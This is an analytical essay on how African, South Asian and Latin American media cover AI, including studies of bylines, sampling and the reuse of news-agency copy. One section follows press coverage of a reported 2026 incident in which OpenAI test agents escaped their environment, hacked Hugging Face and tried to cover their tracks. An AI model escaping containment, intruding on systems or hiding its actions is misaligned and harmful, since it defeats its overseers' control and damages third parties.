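On these figures, African authors wrote slightly more than Western ones, 29% against 26%. Yet Nkoala and colleagues state in their abstract that "Western authors dominate coverage", and they later write that Western voices outnumber African journalists. In their summary for general readers, allAfrica's *Hype and Western Values Are Shaping AI Reporting in Africa*, they repeat the percentages but claim only that Western organisations and journalists have "considerable influence", which is easier to defend.

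The figures for bylines and for author categories also conflict. The shares for AFP, Reuters, the BBC and CNN add up to more than the 21% given for all Western news organisations. Nkoala and colleagues describe Research Snipers as non-African but do not name its home country. If it is Asian, its 13% exceeds the 12% given for all Asian news organisations. The author categories in the text add up to 84%, though press releases may account for some of the gap. The paper also lists a separate 4% for "African-based news entities", even though the 29% category already includes African news entities.

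Adding the 5% for Western journalists to the 24% from the bylines would bring the Western share to 29%, equal to the African share. Counting Research Snipers as Western would raise the Western share to 42%, a clear lead. The paper's main conclusion about authorship therefore depends largely on the nationality of one gadget website. The broader claim that foreign authors outnumbered African ones in this sample has better support and is probably true, because Western and Asian authors together wrote 38% of the articles.

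A ranking of bylines also makes news agencies look more dominant than they are. All of AFP's journalists can appear under one byline, whereas African reporters often sign their own names. The 29% from African authors is about 210 articles, which 150 different people could have written, none of them ranking near the top of the list. Bylines are a weak guide to an article's perspective too. AFP has a large presence in Africa, so a reporter in Nairobi may have written a story that is counted as Western. A story with a Ghanaian byline may be a lightly edited announcement from Google.

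The AFP headlines quoted in the paper show that news agency stories can play down alarming claims as well as spread them. In March 2023 the Ghanaian site Yen published "Musk's AI letter is a 'hot mess' of hype, say critics". The letter was the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause in AI training, which Elon Musk had signed. In July, the website of Eye Radio in South Sudan carried a lighter AFP story in which robots at the United Nations said they could run the world better. Nkoala and colleagues do not break down subjects by author, so their data cannot show whether agencies wrote more of the warnings about catastrophe than African journalists did.

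### How the sampling affects the percentages

The articles come from CivicSignal, a news database run by Code for Africa, a network of civic technology and data journalism laboratories. A search for African news from the period produced 44,572 links. Nkoala and colleagues kept those with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the headline, which left 7,699 articles from 26 countries, and 73% of them came from South Africa and Nigeria.

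To keep these two countries from dominating the sample, the researchers planned to pick 100 articles at random from each of the six countries with the most articles and to use every article from the other 20. Their table of results differs somewhat from this plan. For instance, they used all 146 Ugandan articles but only 80 Kenyan ones.

| Country | Articles found | Articles selected | % of those found | % of those selected |
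|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 2,849 | 100 | 37.0 | 10.5 |
| Nigeria | 2,749 | 100 | 35.7 | 10.5 |
| Ghana | 893 | 89 | 11.6 | 9.4 |
| Kenya | 598 | 80 | 7.8 | 8.4 |
| Uganda | 146 | 146 | 1.9 | 15.4 |
| Libya | 116 | 85 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Mali | 71 | 71 | 0.9 | 7.5 |
| 19 other countries | 277 | 277 | 3.6 | 29.2 |

South Africa and Nigeria made up 73% of the articles found but 21% of those selected, while the share from Uganda, Libya and Mali rose from 4% to 32%. Selecting articles this way is sensible for learning about countries that would otherwise hardly appear, but it means that percentages of the selected articles can't be read as percentages of all African news about AI.

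To see how large the effect could be, suppose that agencies wrote 10% of the articles in South Africa and Nigeria and 30% of those everywhere else. Because those two countries account for 21% of the selected articles but 73% of the full set, agencies would have written about 26% of the selected articles and about 15% of the full set. If the two rates were reversed, the shares would be about 14% and 25%. Either pattern is possible, because large newspapers can afford both more reporters and more agency subscriptions.

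Research Snipers, the second most common author in the sample, may rank so high because of how the articles were sampled. The only Research Snipers article the paper quotes, on machine learning in property markets, appeared in the Tripoli Post, a Libyan site. Research Snipers wrote about 94 of the 724 selected articles and Libya supplied 85, so they cannot all be Libyan. But if 50 or 60 appeared in the Tripoli Post, the high rank would be largely due to Libya, which supplied 1.5% of the articles found.

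Nkoala and colleagues could correct for this by weighting the articles. Each selected South African article represents about 28 that the search found, each Nigerian one about 27 and each Ugandan one only itself. A weighted average would estimate the share of all 7,699 articles that came from AFP or from African journalists. Unweighted averages for each country would also be useful, because a reader in Kampala sees the Ugandan mix of articles.

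The calculation needs author figures by country, which the paper does not give, and the country mix of the final sample. The researchers selected 948 articles, but 224 had dead links or text they could not open, and the paper does not report which countries lost the most articles. Even before this loss, eight of the 26 countries had four or fewer articles each, so the study provides little more than anecdotes about them.

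### Technology pages and business pages

Technology sections published 36% of the articles, general news sections 24% and business sections 19%. Opinion pages published 6%, internet news and science 5% each, entertainment 2% and education 1%. The text also gives 21% for "other", which brings the total to 119%. Without it, the total is 98%, so the 21 may be a number of articles, or about 3%, in which case the three main figures are still correct.

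Nkoala and colleagues treat the section an article appears in as part of its framing. They draw on the American literary theorist Kenneth Burke, who argued that people are persuaded when they feel they have something in common with the speaker. An article on a technology page addresses readers as people interested in new tools, while one on a business page addresses them as people who want to make money from those tools. The researchers conclude that African news sites present AI mainly as useful, and that this may leave less room for coverage of its effects on employment, inequality and culture.

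Placement is fairly weak evidence for this. Few news sites have a section for ethics or inequality, so an article about AI and unemployment would probably appear under technology, business or general news. An investigation of how a lender's algorithm treats poor applicants could run in the business section without favouring the lender. The technology figure may also depend on a few suppliers. If every Research Snipers article ran in a technology section, that website would account for more than a third of the 36%.

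Journalists' own accounts give the conclusion some support. The journalists described in Commbox's *AI in the media Kenya and South Africa* admitted that many of their stories were reactive.

*Friend or Foe?* (2020), by Susan Brokensha, examined how online news outlets in South Africa framed AI. According to Nkoala and colleagues, the most common topic in her data was "Business, finance, and the economy", so the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 probably did not create the economic view of AI, at least in South Africa. Brokensha classified articles by topic and Nkoala and colleagues classified them by section, so the two results cannot show whether business coverage has grown or shrunk. Hope in technology is even older. Gado Alzouma wrote in 2005 that in nearly every decade since the end of colonialism, people had celebrated some new technology as a way for poor countries to overcome their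 problems.

Nkoala and colleagues also listed the 60 most frequent words in the articles, leaving out words such as "the". "Technology", "data", "company", "business", "Google", "Microsoft" and "ChatGPT" were prominent. The list included "he" and "his" but no feminine pronouns. This suggests the articles mostly quoted or discussed men, though it does not show whether the same is true of other African news.

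The researchers also found that the words "Africa" and "African" were relatively rare, and they take this as a sign that the articles paid little attention to African needs. But a Kenyan journalist writing about Kenyan farmers would have more reason to write "Kenya" than "Africa". Counting the names of countries, cities and local companies would better measure how local the coverage is.

### Hopeful, fearful and pragmatic articles

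The researchers counted words and bylines, and also read the articles for the values and fears they appealed to. They found three strands. In the hopeful articles, writers promised that AI would improve farming, public administration, health care and small businesses. The Midweek Sun in Botswana wrote that it could "revolutionise systems". In Burke's terms, such an article appeals to a frustration that writer and reader share, for instance with slow offices or outdated farming methods, and presents AI as the solution.

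The fearful articles covered many dangers. The East African wrote about job losses, and News South Africa used the word "bloodbath". Others were about deepfakes, imitations of musicians and sexual extortion. On 2 May 2023, Zambia24 warned of AI's "growing dangers" and Uganda's Nile Post called it "quite scary". The day before, the press had reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google and was warning about AI. Both articles may well have been about him, in which case one of the best-known warnings about AI reached readers in Zambia and Uganda within about a day.

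Pragmatic articles, such as some in Chad's Alwihda Info and Kenya's KahawaTungu, explained how AI tools work or reported new developments without much enthusiasm or alarm. Nkoala and colleagues think earlier research has neglected this kind of coverage, and see some value in it for policymakers weighing AI's benefits against its risks.

The paper gives no percentages for the three strands. It reports that optimism often "dwarfed" the negative articles, but not by how much. Three members of the team independently coded some of the articles and settled their disagreements by discussion, but they do not report how often they agreed. The missing counts matter because accounts of the study differ. The article for allAfrica states that discussion of employment was largely missing, while the journal paper describes "numerous" worried articles and gives job losses as one of the main worries. Without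 counts, readers also cannot compare the result with Allaham and colleagues' data, in which South African outlets mentioned harms in about as large a share of their AI articles as British outlets did.

The researchers also argue that African news media contribute to AI hype, but their definition of hype is too broad. They say hopeful articles feed hype by exaggerating benefits, fearful ones by exaggerating disruption, and pragmatic ones by making readers more interested in AI. Almost any article about AI would then support their argument. A narrower definition, such as claims about AI's abilities that go beyond the evidence, would let researchers distinguish exaggerated articles from sober ones. It would also be more useful for studying coverage of catastrophic risk, because an article about losing control of AI is not hype if the danger is real.

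Nkoala and colleagues worry that fearful coverage could make governments too cautious, delay useful technology and widen the gap between Africa and richer regions, so they do not want African newspapers simply to print more warnings. They partly share the development frame they measure, as do the people behind the Latin American index.

### Jobs and dependency in articles about journalism

A smaller study, *Friends or Foes?* (Mohammed, Elega and colleagues, 2024), gives figures for jobs and for dependency on foreign technology, but only in articles about how AI affects journalism in Africa. It covers 73 articles from 52 outlets, found through Google News and published from 2021 to 2024. About a third of the articles are from or about Nigeria. The sample is "Africa-focused", but some of the outlets, such as Reuters and Voice of America, are not African.

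Ethical problems such as bias and misinformation came up in 35 articles (48%). Concerns about the power of large technology companies appeared in 19 (26%), about dependence on foreign technology in nine (12%) and about journalists losing their jobs in three (4%). Dependence on foreign technology came up much more often in this sample than in the Latin American counts. One article, from a site called The African, described African countries as in "highly asymmetrical and dangerously dependent relationships" with large technology companies. It pointed to data that leaves the continent for foreign data centres and helps to train foreign algorithms.

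The figure for jobs is probably too low. At least four headlines in the list of articles are about whether AI will replace journalists, including "Will Artificial Intelligence Render Nigerian Journalists Unemployed?" Mohammed and colleagues may have counted only articles that were mainly about job losses, and filed others under ethics. Some articles mentioned the fear to dismiss it. Kadaria Ahmed, founder of the Nigerian station RadioNow, told Premium Times that AI would not take your job "unless you are a lazy journalist".

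News organisations are also not neutral about large technology companies, because Google and Meta compete with them for advertising. A Premium Times article in the sample complained about this. A newspaper might worry about these companies' power over the media while welcoming their data centres and start-up programmes on its business pages. The 12% and 26% are therefore not estimates of the share of all African AI news that treats dependency as a problem.

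Mohammed and colleagues used NVivo software to score the tone of the articles and checked some of the results by hand. The program rated 55% moderately positive, 36% moderately negative and 4% very negative. They call the coverage predominantly positive, though the majority is fairly small. Coverage of AI's financial effects was cautious, with only 14 articles predicting that it would improve news organisations' finances and 22 describing its financial effect so far as limited. Several articles reported on conferences, fellowships and training workshops, where speakers usually encourage people to use AI. The articles quoted people who worked in the industry most often, followed by technology experts.

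### Languages and broadcasts

Nkoala and colleagues describe their 26 countries as Anglophone, but the list includes Chad, Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso, where French has long been the main language of the press. These countries qualified because their news collections contained headlines with the English terms. An article headlined "L'intelligence artificielle au Sénégal" would have failed the filter. Senegal had 21 links in the original search and none after filtering. Zimbabwe also dropped out, although it has an English-language press.

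The English articles from French-speaking countries can be odd material for a study of local journalism. One of the three from Burkina Faso, an overview of television and audio advertising from Terminus, seems to be a company's marketing text. Mali's 71 articles make up a larger share of the selection than those of most English-speaking countries, but they are probably a poor guide to what Malians read about AI.

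Mohammed and colleagues did not restrict their search by language, but they used English search terms and report that every article they found was in English. This is not strictly true, since one came from BBC Pidgin with the headline "AI chatbots fit cause chaos for social media?" Neither study provides figures for news in French, Arabic, Portuguese, Swahili or Hausa. Nkoala and colleagues recommend studying Portuguese-, French- and Arabic-speaking Africa and news in indigenous languages.

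Including the missing languages could change the findings about who writes the news. French-language sites might carry even more AFP copy because they can print it untranslated, while a Hausa or Swahili site might run a translated report under the translator's name.

Both studies include the websites of radio stations, such as Eye Radio and Radio Nigeria, but not their broadcasts. A station may publish a few English articles online while its presenters discuss the news in several other languages, take calls from listeners and interview local officials. Researchers would have to record and transcribe these programmes before coding them. Bylines would be of little help in identifying who wrote a story, because a newsreader can read out an agency report without mentioning the agency.

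## Copy from news agencies and the path of catastrophic-risk stories

AFP and Reuters wrote 21% of the African articles about AI that Nkoala and colleagues analysed. It is harder to tell whether agencies supply most of the warnings about catastrophe, because newsrooms change agency copy as they pass it on.

### How a report travels

Newspapers jointly set up the first news agencies in the 1830s and 1840s to make foreign correspondence cheaper and extend its reach, according to *The Agency Makes the (Online) News World Go Round* (Boumans, Trilling and colleagues, 2018). A newspaper today typically pays a subscription and may then print whatever the agency sends.

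Suppose a Reuters reporter in Washington writes about an accident involving AI. Subscribers around the world receive the text at about the same time. An English-language website in Delhi can publish it within minutes under a new headline, perhaps without the last few paragraphs. A newspaper in Hindi or Portuguese has to translate it first and will often shorten it. A domestic agency, such as PTI or ANI in India, may combine it with other reports, add a comment from an Indian minister and send the result to its own subscribers under its own name. A reporter whose employer subscribes to no agency can retell the story from any of these versions, and the retelling may not mention Reuters.

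Rewriting by a domestic agency is particularly hard to trace. In *Rewrite the News*, Kuntur, Smirnova and colleagues (2026) studied the Slovenian Press Agency, which has few journalists abroad and receives foreign reports under exchange agreements. They compared 1,037 of its English-language articles, from about four weeks in 2023 and four in 2025, with 237,551 articles from 15 foreign agencies in seven languages. Their software turned each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that an English sentence could match a German one. They counted a sentence in the agency's articles as reused if it closely matched one the agency had received earlier the same day.

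They found reuse in 387 articles, or 37%. The abstract gives 52%, possibly because someone divided 387 by 749, the number of articles collected for 2025 alone. Only 4.4% of the matches paired one sentence with one source sentence. The journalists usually merged, split or summarised foreign material, and they tended to write the opening themselves, so an article could look original to anyone who read only the first paragraph.

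This method probably overcounts somewhat, since two agencies that report the same speech independently will produce similar sentences. It also gives high scores to sentences that share a subject but differ in meaning, so it can't show whether a foreign warning about AI was still a warning after the rewrite, which researchers would need to know to study framing.

### What bylines miss

Boumans and colleagues identified agency copy by comparing texts, then checked whether the articles credited the agency. They collected the 2014 output of ANP, the main Dutch news agency, and 247,161 articles from three newspapers and the news site Nu.nl. For each article, they calculated the cosine similarity to recent agency reports, a measure of how far two texts use the same words, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical vocabulary. They counted an article as based on agency copy if it scored at least 0.65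 against a report from the same day or the previous two days.

The last column of the table multiplies the first two, to show what a researcher who relied on credits would have found.

| Outlet | % of articles based on agency copy | % of these that credit the agency | % found by counting credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Volkskrant (print) | 16 | 70 | 11 |
| De Telegraaf (print) | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Metro (print) | 48 | 94 | 45 |
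| Nu.nl (online) | 75 | 96 | 72 |

Counting agency credits works fairly well for Metro and Nu.nl, but it misses nearly a third of the agency copy in De Volkskrant and all of it in De Telegraaf. These errors distort comparisons between outlets as well as totals, because an outlet that never credits its agency appears to have the most independent newsroom.

These percentages come from one rich country in 2014 and can't be applied to India or Kenya. Results also vary between studies. *Detecting textual reuse in news stories, at scale*, which uses a different matching method, finds less reuse of agency copy than earlier research suggested.

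Text matching can also overcount agency copy, because a newspaper's article will look like agency copy if the newspaper and the agency both copied the same press release. Boumans and colleagues argue that this hardly ever happens in the Dutch press. Coverage of the ICRIER survey suggests that it may happen more often in India.

A researcher who relied on a news archive such as LexisNexis would also miss much of the agency copy. For licensing reasons, the database lists an American agency story only once, however many newspapers print it. Boumans and colleagues cite a comparison with Google News in which LexisNexis lacked half or more of the stories in major newspapers.

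Some syndicated copy is domestic. The South African site Daily Maverick (2025) published a summary by Nkoala and colleagues of their study, and the summary also appeared on allAfrica. Three of the four authors work at South African universities, so a coder who treated all republished articles as imports would misclassify this one.

### The table nobody has published

None of the studies of India, Africa and Latin America discussed so far reports how many articles on catastrophic risk came from each kind of author, although Sandoval coded both the articles' origins and the fears they expressed. Without that count, researchers can't test whether warnings of catastrophe come mainly from news agencies.

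The missing count would not take much work. Existential risk came up in 2.8% of all AI articles in the 27-country preprint. At that rate, about 20 of Nkoala and colleagues' 724 articles would mention it. If AFP and Reuters wrote about it no more often than anyone else, they would have written 21% of those, or about four. If they wrote most of them, as the claim implies, they would have written at least 11. With an expected number of four, 11 or more would occur by chance in fewer than one sample in a thousand. So 20 articles could be enough to distinguish between these two possibilities, but not to detect a much smaller difference.

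A high share of agency copy among catastrophic-risk stories would still need to be compared with the share among other foreign stories. Most of the companies that build frontier AI, and many of the people who warn about it, are in the United States or Britain, and African newspapers may rely on agencies for nearly all their news from there. If AFP and Reuters wrote 60% of the stories about catastrophic risk and also 60% of the stories about new American phones, the warnings would be coming from agencies because they were foreign news, and the figures would not show whether African journalists were especially reluctant to cover catastrophe. A useful study would compare the agency share of catastrophic-risk stories set abroad with that of other AI stories set abroad.

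The byline also shows only one kind of foreign influence. If a staff reporter in Buenos Aires interviews nobody and quotes three American scientists, the article has a local byline but reports foreign opinions. Recording the nationality of the people who give the warnings would reveal this.

### One incident in Indian, Pakistani and Singaporean news

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. AI agents are programs that can carry out tasks with little human supervision. Seven articles from five outlets show what can happen to such a story before it reaches readers. They are only examples, so they cannot show how much attention the incident received in any country.

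OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Hindustan Times published *OpenAI says AI agent escaped security test, hacked Hugging Face systems* (2026) in its World News section early on 23 July, Indian time. The headline attributes the news to OpenAI, whose announcement was public, so a journalist in Delhi could have worked directly from it. Prompt coverage alone is therefore not evidence of agency copy.

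Reuters then reported details that were not in the announcement. People familiar with the investigation told its reporters that OpenAI had not noticed what its agent was doing until well after the attack. *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*, published by the Indian news outlet Republic World, reads like a nearly unedited copy of that report. It contains the sentence "Reuters could not establish if these incidents were linked" and the claim that many details "are being reported here for the first time". The words "opens new tab", which Reuters' website attaches to links, are left in the middle of another sentence.

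The headline is less accurate than the article below it. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI failed to notice it for about a week. Someone who saw only the headline would think the attack had lasted a week.

Republic World's article also links the incident to catastrophic risk, saying it evoked science fiction scenarios of humans losing control of dangerous AI. If the text is Reuters', the loss-of-control frame reached Indian readers through a foreign agency.

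Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent hacked Hugging Face, went undetected for days* retells the same report and credits Reuters repeatedly. Republic World writes that an OpenAI spokeswoman alleged inaccuracies in Reuters' reporting but "didn't respond when asked to describe them", while the Hindustan Times writes that she "did not explain what those inaccuracies were when asked". A search for identical phrases would miss much of this overlap, but a comparison of vocabulary or meaning would probably find it.

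The Hindustan Times article quotes Marley Smith of the World Ethical Data Foundation, whose remarks it attributes to Reuters, and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, an organisation that studies AI agents. In August, after OpenAI and a group of independent investigators had published reports on the attack, CNA in Singapore ran *OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in 700-strong swarm, tried to cover tracks*. The article has an agency-style Washington dateline and also quotes Ladish, this time on what the agents' behaviour might mean. Boumans and colleagues mention earlier research suggesting that agencies rely more than other media on routine and elite sources. Two articles hardly prove this, but they show how one expert known to an agency reporter can end up explaining AI risk to readers in several countries.

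The Hindustan Times published *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* (2026) at 5.32 am Indian time on 27 August, when it was still the evening of the 26th in Washington. The "over" in the headline makes the number of agents sound slightly larger than CNA's "roughly 700" or the "around 700" in the Hindustan Times' own summary.

The September coverage shows most clearly how a byline can mislead. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* is a report from Washington based on what researchers told Reuters about suspicious activity in May, two months before the main attack. Pakistan's The News International published a story with the same central facts, *OpenAI autonomous agents probed Hugging Face for vulnerabilities weeks before major breach* (2026), under the name of a staff writer, Hafsa Naeem Baig. Its headline replaces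 "weaknesses" with "vulnerabilities", "hack" with "breach" and "two months" with "weeks". The article appears to follow the Reuters report, but anyone counting bylines would record it as Pakistani journalism, even if the body of the text credited Reuters.

The Straits Times also placed a summary labelled "AI generated" above its article. The summary is about hacking, but its last point mentions calls for a temporary slowdown in AI development, and some readers may have first come across the proposal there. A content analysis that coded only the main subject of each article would classify this article as cybersecurity and miss the proposal.

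### Warnings that need no agency

Foreign outlets can also reach readers directly. In *A Discourse Analysis of AI Narratives in Spanish Speakers' Social Media Platforms*, Urbina Montana and Buzzo examined 300 posts on X from CNN en Español and BBC Mundo, which belong to northern broadcasters, and from Infobae and Telesur, which are based in Latin America. The posts were from September 2024 to January 2025 and contained the Spanish for "artificial intelligence". The search would have missed posts that used only the abbreviation "IA", and there may have been many, since X favours short posts.

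Infobae published 235 of the 300 posts, CNN en Español 32, Telesur 25 and BBC Mundo eight. The two northern outlets, CNN en Español and BBC Mundo, account for only 13% of the posts. But CNN en Español had 22.5 million followers, compared with five million for BBC Mundo, two million for Telesur and 1.3 million for Infobae. Multiplying each outlet's posts by its followers gives the northern outlets about 68% of the potential audience. Followers don't see every post, so this doesn't measure what people read. It does show that counting articles or posts can make foreign media look much less important than they are.

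Urbina Montana and Buzzo found that journalists often described AI development as a race or a battle, and used verbs such as "thinks" and "rebels" that make AI sound human. The coverage also reflected the outlets' politics. Telesur relayed a statement by Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president, that imperialism was using AI to attack countries, while CNN en Español focused on business.

Some posts also warned about dangers to humanity as a whole. One BBC Mundo post was about someone who had "denounced the dangers of artificial intelligence for humanity", and the outlet cited Geoffrey Hinton as a Nobel laureate. Urbina Montana and Buzzo report that the posts relied heavily on famous people such as Hinton and Elon Musk to give claims authority. If so, a reader in Lima could get the same warning from Hinton through BBC Mundo, Infobae's own journalists or an agency report in a local newspaper.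 The warning would be imported in all three cases, but only the last would count as agency copy.

Urbina Montana and Buzzo attribute the prevalence of fears about jobs and existential risk to X's algorithms, which favour emotional content. That is plausible, but they do not report how many posts expressed such fears, and they did not test what the algorithm promoted or record which posts led to agency copy. Because 78% of the posts came from Infobae, their general observations may mostly describe that outlet.

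### Does agency copy replace local reporting?

In the 1970s, many newly independent countries complained that a few Western news agencies decided what people abroad read about them and chose much of the foreign news their own people read. A UNESCO commission chaired by the Irish politician Seán MacBride took up the complaint in *Many Voices, One World* (1980), which called for a more balanced flow of news and stronger media in developing countries. Critics in the West feared that governments would use the plan to control journalists, and the dispute helped lead the United States to leave UNESCO at the end of 1984 and Britain to leave a year later.

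Critics of the news agencies usually want newspapers to print less foreign copy. But if agencies do supply most of the warnings about catastrophic AI risk, a newspaper that cancelled its subscription might stop covering that risk at all. Stronger domestic agencies would not necessarily fill the gap. According to Boumans and colleagues, only about 15% of the world's national agencies operate without state support, and an agency that depends on a government with large AI ambitions may be reluctant to dwell on how AI could go wrong.

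The case against agency copy is that it makes news uniform. *A gatekeeper among gatekeepers*, a study of Dutch political news, found that online newspapers depended heavily on the news agency ANP and were very similar as a result. An editor with a finished Reuters article about the Hugging Face attack may see little reason to pay for a second one. A local reporter could have asked questions that a reporter in Washington is unlikely to ask for Indian readers, such as which Indian companies store their models on Hugging Face or whether any ministry had a plan for such an attack.

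Similar articles across outlets do not prove that agency copy displaced original reporting, however, because without it the outlets might have published nothing on the subject. Boumans and colleagues worry about ANP's dominance, but they also expect that Dutch online news would lose much of its content if the agency collapsed. *A gatekeeper among gatekeepers* compared 1996, 2008 and 2013 and found that ANP's influence on printed newspapers had grown only a little, although Dutch newspapers made severe cuts over roughly the same period. This is slight evidence against displacement in print.

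The more convincing view is that agencies supply coverage of incidents inside AI companies that local newsrooms could not produce. Reuters' account of the July attack depended on several confidential sources close to OpenAI, and few newsrooms in Lagos or São Paulo have the money or contacts to find such people. In the study listed by Commbox, reporters in Kenya and South Africa also said that editors often resist their stories about AI and technology. Where editors resist such stories, cancelling the agency subscription would probably not free any space for local reporting on AI.

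Crowding out is more plausible once the first report is out, when the remaining questions are local and easy to pursue. An editor who thinks the agency has covered the story may turn down a follow-up that would have taken a few phone calls. Researchers could look for crowding out by tracking newspapers that drop or gain an agency contract. If local stories about AI risk became more common after a contract ended, that would be evidence of crowding out. If the subject disappeared from the newspaper instead, the newspaper had been covering it only because of the agency.

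## Interviews on why newsrooms cover AI as they do

When a newspaper prints a Reuters story about AI instead of writing its own, the byline doesn't show why. The paper may have had no reporter to spare, the reporter may not have known anyone to call, or the editor may have thought the subject wasn't worth the effort. Researchers can ask journalists for the reason, although their answers have problems too.

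### Reporters and editors in Kenya and South Africa

In 2026 DW Akademie, the media training arm of the German broadcaster DW, and the Centre for Information Integrity in Africa (CINIA), in Stellenbosch, published a 27-page study of AI coverage in Kenya and South Africa, based on interviews with journalists and an analysis of published stories. The conclusions, which Commbox quotes at length, don't state how many journalists were interviewed or name their newsrooms, so a word like "often" could refer to most of the interviewees or only a few.

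Reporters told the researchers that editors often resisted their proposals for stories about AI and technology. DW Akademie and CINIA suggest that fear of what AI will do to media jobs may be one reason. This is a guess about editors' motives based on reporters' accounts. Some editors may have only been asking for a better story, which a reporter with a vague proposal could remember as hostility. Fear for jobs could also make editors want to publish more about AI.

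The researchers found that stories could be too positive, promising development and social change, or negative, presenting big technology companies as extractive or AI as a source of disinformation. They object more to the lack of detail about what AI does in African countries than to either frame. Newsrooms tend to cover AI as a business, security or technology story and seldom examine its geopolitical side.

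DW Akademie and CINIA attribute much of this to companies selling AI, whose one-sided optimism fills a gap left by undeveloped policies and overstretched newsrooms. Harmful side effects often go unreported unless somebody investigates, as the journalist Swart did with surveillance cameras. Besides training and money, they recommend borrowing precedents from abroad, which is cheap. For instance, a Kenyan reporter could take an Australian rule on social media and ask Kenyan officials whether they want something similar. The same method would work for catastrophic risk, because a reporter could ask a minister in Nairobi what the government would do if AI agents attacked a Kenyan bank without needing a source in California.

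### Twelve specialists and 90 journalists

Fermiano and Goerg covered more countries in *From Hype to Reality* (2025). They worked for the study's publisher, the Pulitzer Center, an American non-profit that funds reporting projects. Between June and September 2024 they interviewed 12 specialists from five continents by video, surveyed 90 journalists and searched a news archive.

Most of the specialists were researchers, lawyers or heads of campaigning organisations. Two were journalists, one ran a data journalism laboratory and one taught journalism, so the group mostly described newsrooms from the outside. Fermiano and Goerg sorted them into optimists, sceptics and critics of AI. The critics, who considered its effects mostly negative, were the largest group. A panel of AI developers would probably have found different faults in the coverage.

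The specialists complained that journalists repeat what companies tell them and treat AI as a single thing, usually ChatGPT. They also thought reporters looked for stories in Silicon Valley and a few other business centres, and neglected the poorer countries whose workers label data for AI systems. One said that journalists miss what independent academics say because they are already at "the company's conference". Another described reporters who know they should be worried about some system, phone an expert to ask why, and then write a story that sounds critical but is no deeper than a press release.

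A few specialists also thought that journalists, influenced by prominent people in the technology industry, paid too much attention to existential risk and so neglected biased algorithms, privacy and working conditions. One compared a famous person's pronouncement to a rock thrown into a lake, because the ripples are easy to report. But stories about catastrophic risk were rare in Allaham and colleagues' sample from roughly the same period, so the specialists probably overestimated how common they were. A few prominent interviews could still have dominated public discussion, which a count of articles would not reveal.

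The archive search has a similar weakness. Between August 2022 and July 2024, it found only 17% fewer English-language stories matching "AI" and "technology" than stories mentioning Gaza, the baseline, but 95% fewer matching "AI" and "bias". Fermiano and Goerg take this as support for the specialists' view that critical stories are rare. But critical stories can also contain "technology", and a report on a wrongful arrest caused by facial recognition may never use "bias".

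### What the survey can show

The 90 journalists came from 32 countries, with 21 from the United States. Ten were from India and 11 from Africa, none of them from South Africa. Twelve were from Latin America, counting the four Mexicans and one Guatemalan whom Fermiano and Goerg include under North America. The Pulitzer Center invited people by email and social media, and they chose whether to respond, so journalists already interested in AI are probably overrepresented. Even so, only half had ever written a story about it. Some of the others may have been describing obstacles that had stopped them from covering AI, and some may have been describing obstacles they only imagined.

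Respondents most often said that a lack of training in "AI accountability reporting" (53%) and a lack of understanding of basic concepts (51%) prevented in-depth reporting on AI in their region. They also named the apparent complexity of the subject (40%), too little awareness or support in the newsroom (39%) and difficulty getting data or sources (34%). Only 18% blamed a lack of audience interest.

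Comparisons between continents are nearly useless because the regional groups are so small. Six of the 11 African respondents (55%) said that bias in AI systems was among the topics the media covered most, but even a random sample of that size would be consistent with a true figure anywhere between about 28% and 79%. Only seven South Americans responded, all of whom said that local coverage lacked depth.

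These answers also describe the coverage journalists remember, which may differ from what newspapers published. Across the whole sample, 39% named bias among the most reported topics, but the archive search suggested that stories about it were rare.

Many of the recommendations follow from the barriers. Journalists wanted training in basic concepts (60%) and accountability reporting (57%), and money for long projects (56%), while 32% wanted better support from editors. The Pulitzer Center has an interest in these results, because it commissioned the study partly to guide its own AI Accountability Network, which trains and supports journalists. People who answer a training organisation's survey may also be unusually likely to want training. These points don't disprove the shortage, but they are a reason not to treat 53% as an estimate for journalists in general.

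Fermiano and Goerg also pass on the specialists' advice to journalists to look for experts without ties to technology companies, work with community groups and start with the people AI affects. Fermiano and Goerg suggest dividing big investigations into smaller stories. A reporter looking into police surveillance could first write about how well a neighbourhood is represented in the data, then about the purchase of the system, and later about how the police learned to use it. A newsroom that followed all this advice would probably cover AI better, but it might write even less about catastrophic risk.

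### Journalists as users of AI

Several other studies have asked journalists in India and Latin America about AI, but mainly about using it as a tool. *Role and perceptions of AI in science journalists' work* (Weitkamp, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) surveyed science journalists in Brazil, India and Britain and found that many used AI for simple tasks such as transcription. The Press Council of South Africa's *How AI is changing journalism in the Global South* summarises a Thomson Reuters Foundation survey of more than 200 journalists in over 70 countries, which was also about how newsrooms use AI. Journalists can use AI every day without ever proposing a story about it, so these surveys reveal little about why such stories do or don't appear.

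Using AI tools may still affect how journalists judge the risks. Journalists and editors interviewed for *Artificial Intelligence and Processing the News Content*, a study of Indian newsrooms, doubted that AI could interpret context and worried about bias. In South Africa, a study published by the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung found that AI tools worked poorly in isiZulu, isiXhosa and Sepedi. A journalist who often has to correct a program's isiZulu might find it hard to believe that AI could escape human control. This is speculation, but researchers could test it by adding a question about catastrophic risk to the next survey.

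Hernandes and Corsi suggest that AI coverage in Brazil is uncritical partly because newsrooms lack experts to write about it, and partly because articles appear in bursts around particular events. They inferred this from the articles and from earlier research. The inference is reasonable, but an article cannot show whether the newspaper had no specialist or had one who was unavailable.

### Four explanations for scarce reporting on catastrophe

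Local reporting on catastrophic risk may be less scarce than people assume, at least in Argentina. Where it is scarce, one plausible reason is that journalists lack access to AI developers. A third of the journalists in the Pulitzer Center survey had trouble getting data or sources, and the specialists said that outsiders can rarely verify AI companies' claims because the companies treat their systems as trade secrets.

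That would explain why a newspaper in Accra gets no scoops from inside OpenAI, but not why it would ignore published safety reports or the warnings of well-known scientists, which it can cover without an inside source. Being close to a story is also not always enough to break it. In their list of good coverage, Fermiano and Goerg credit the American magazine Time with the first story about big technology companies' workers in Kenya, although Kenyan reporters were much closer to them.

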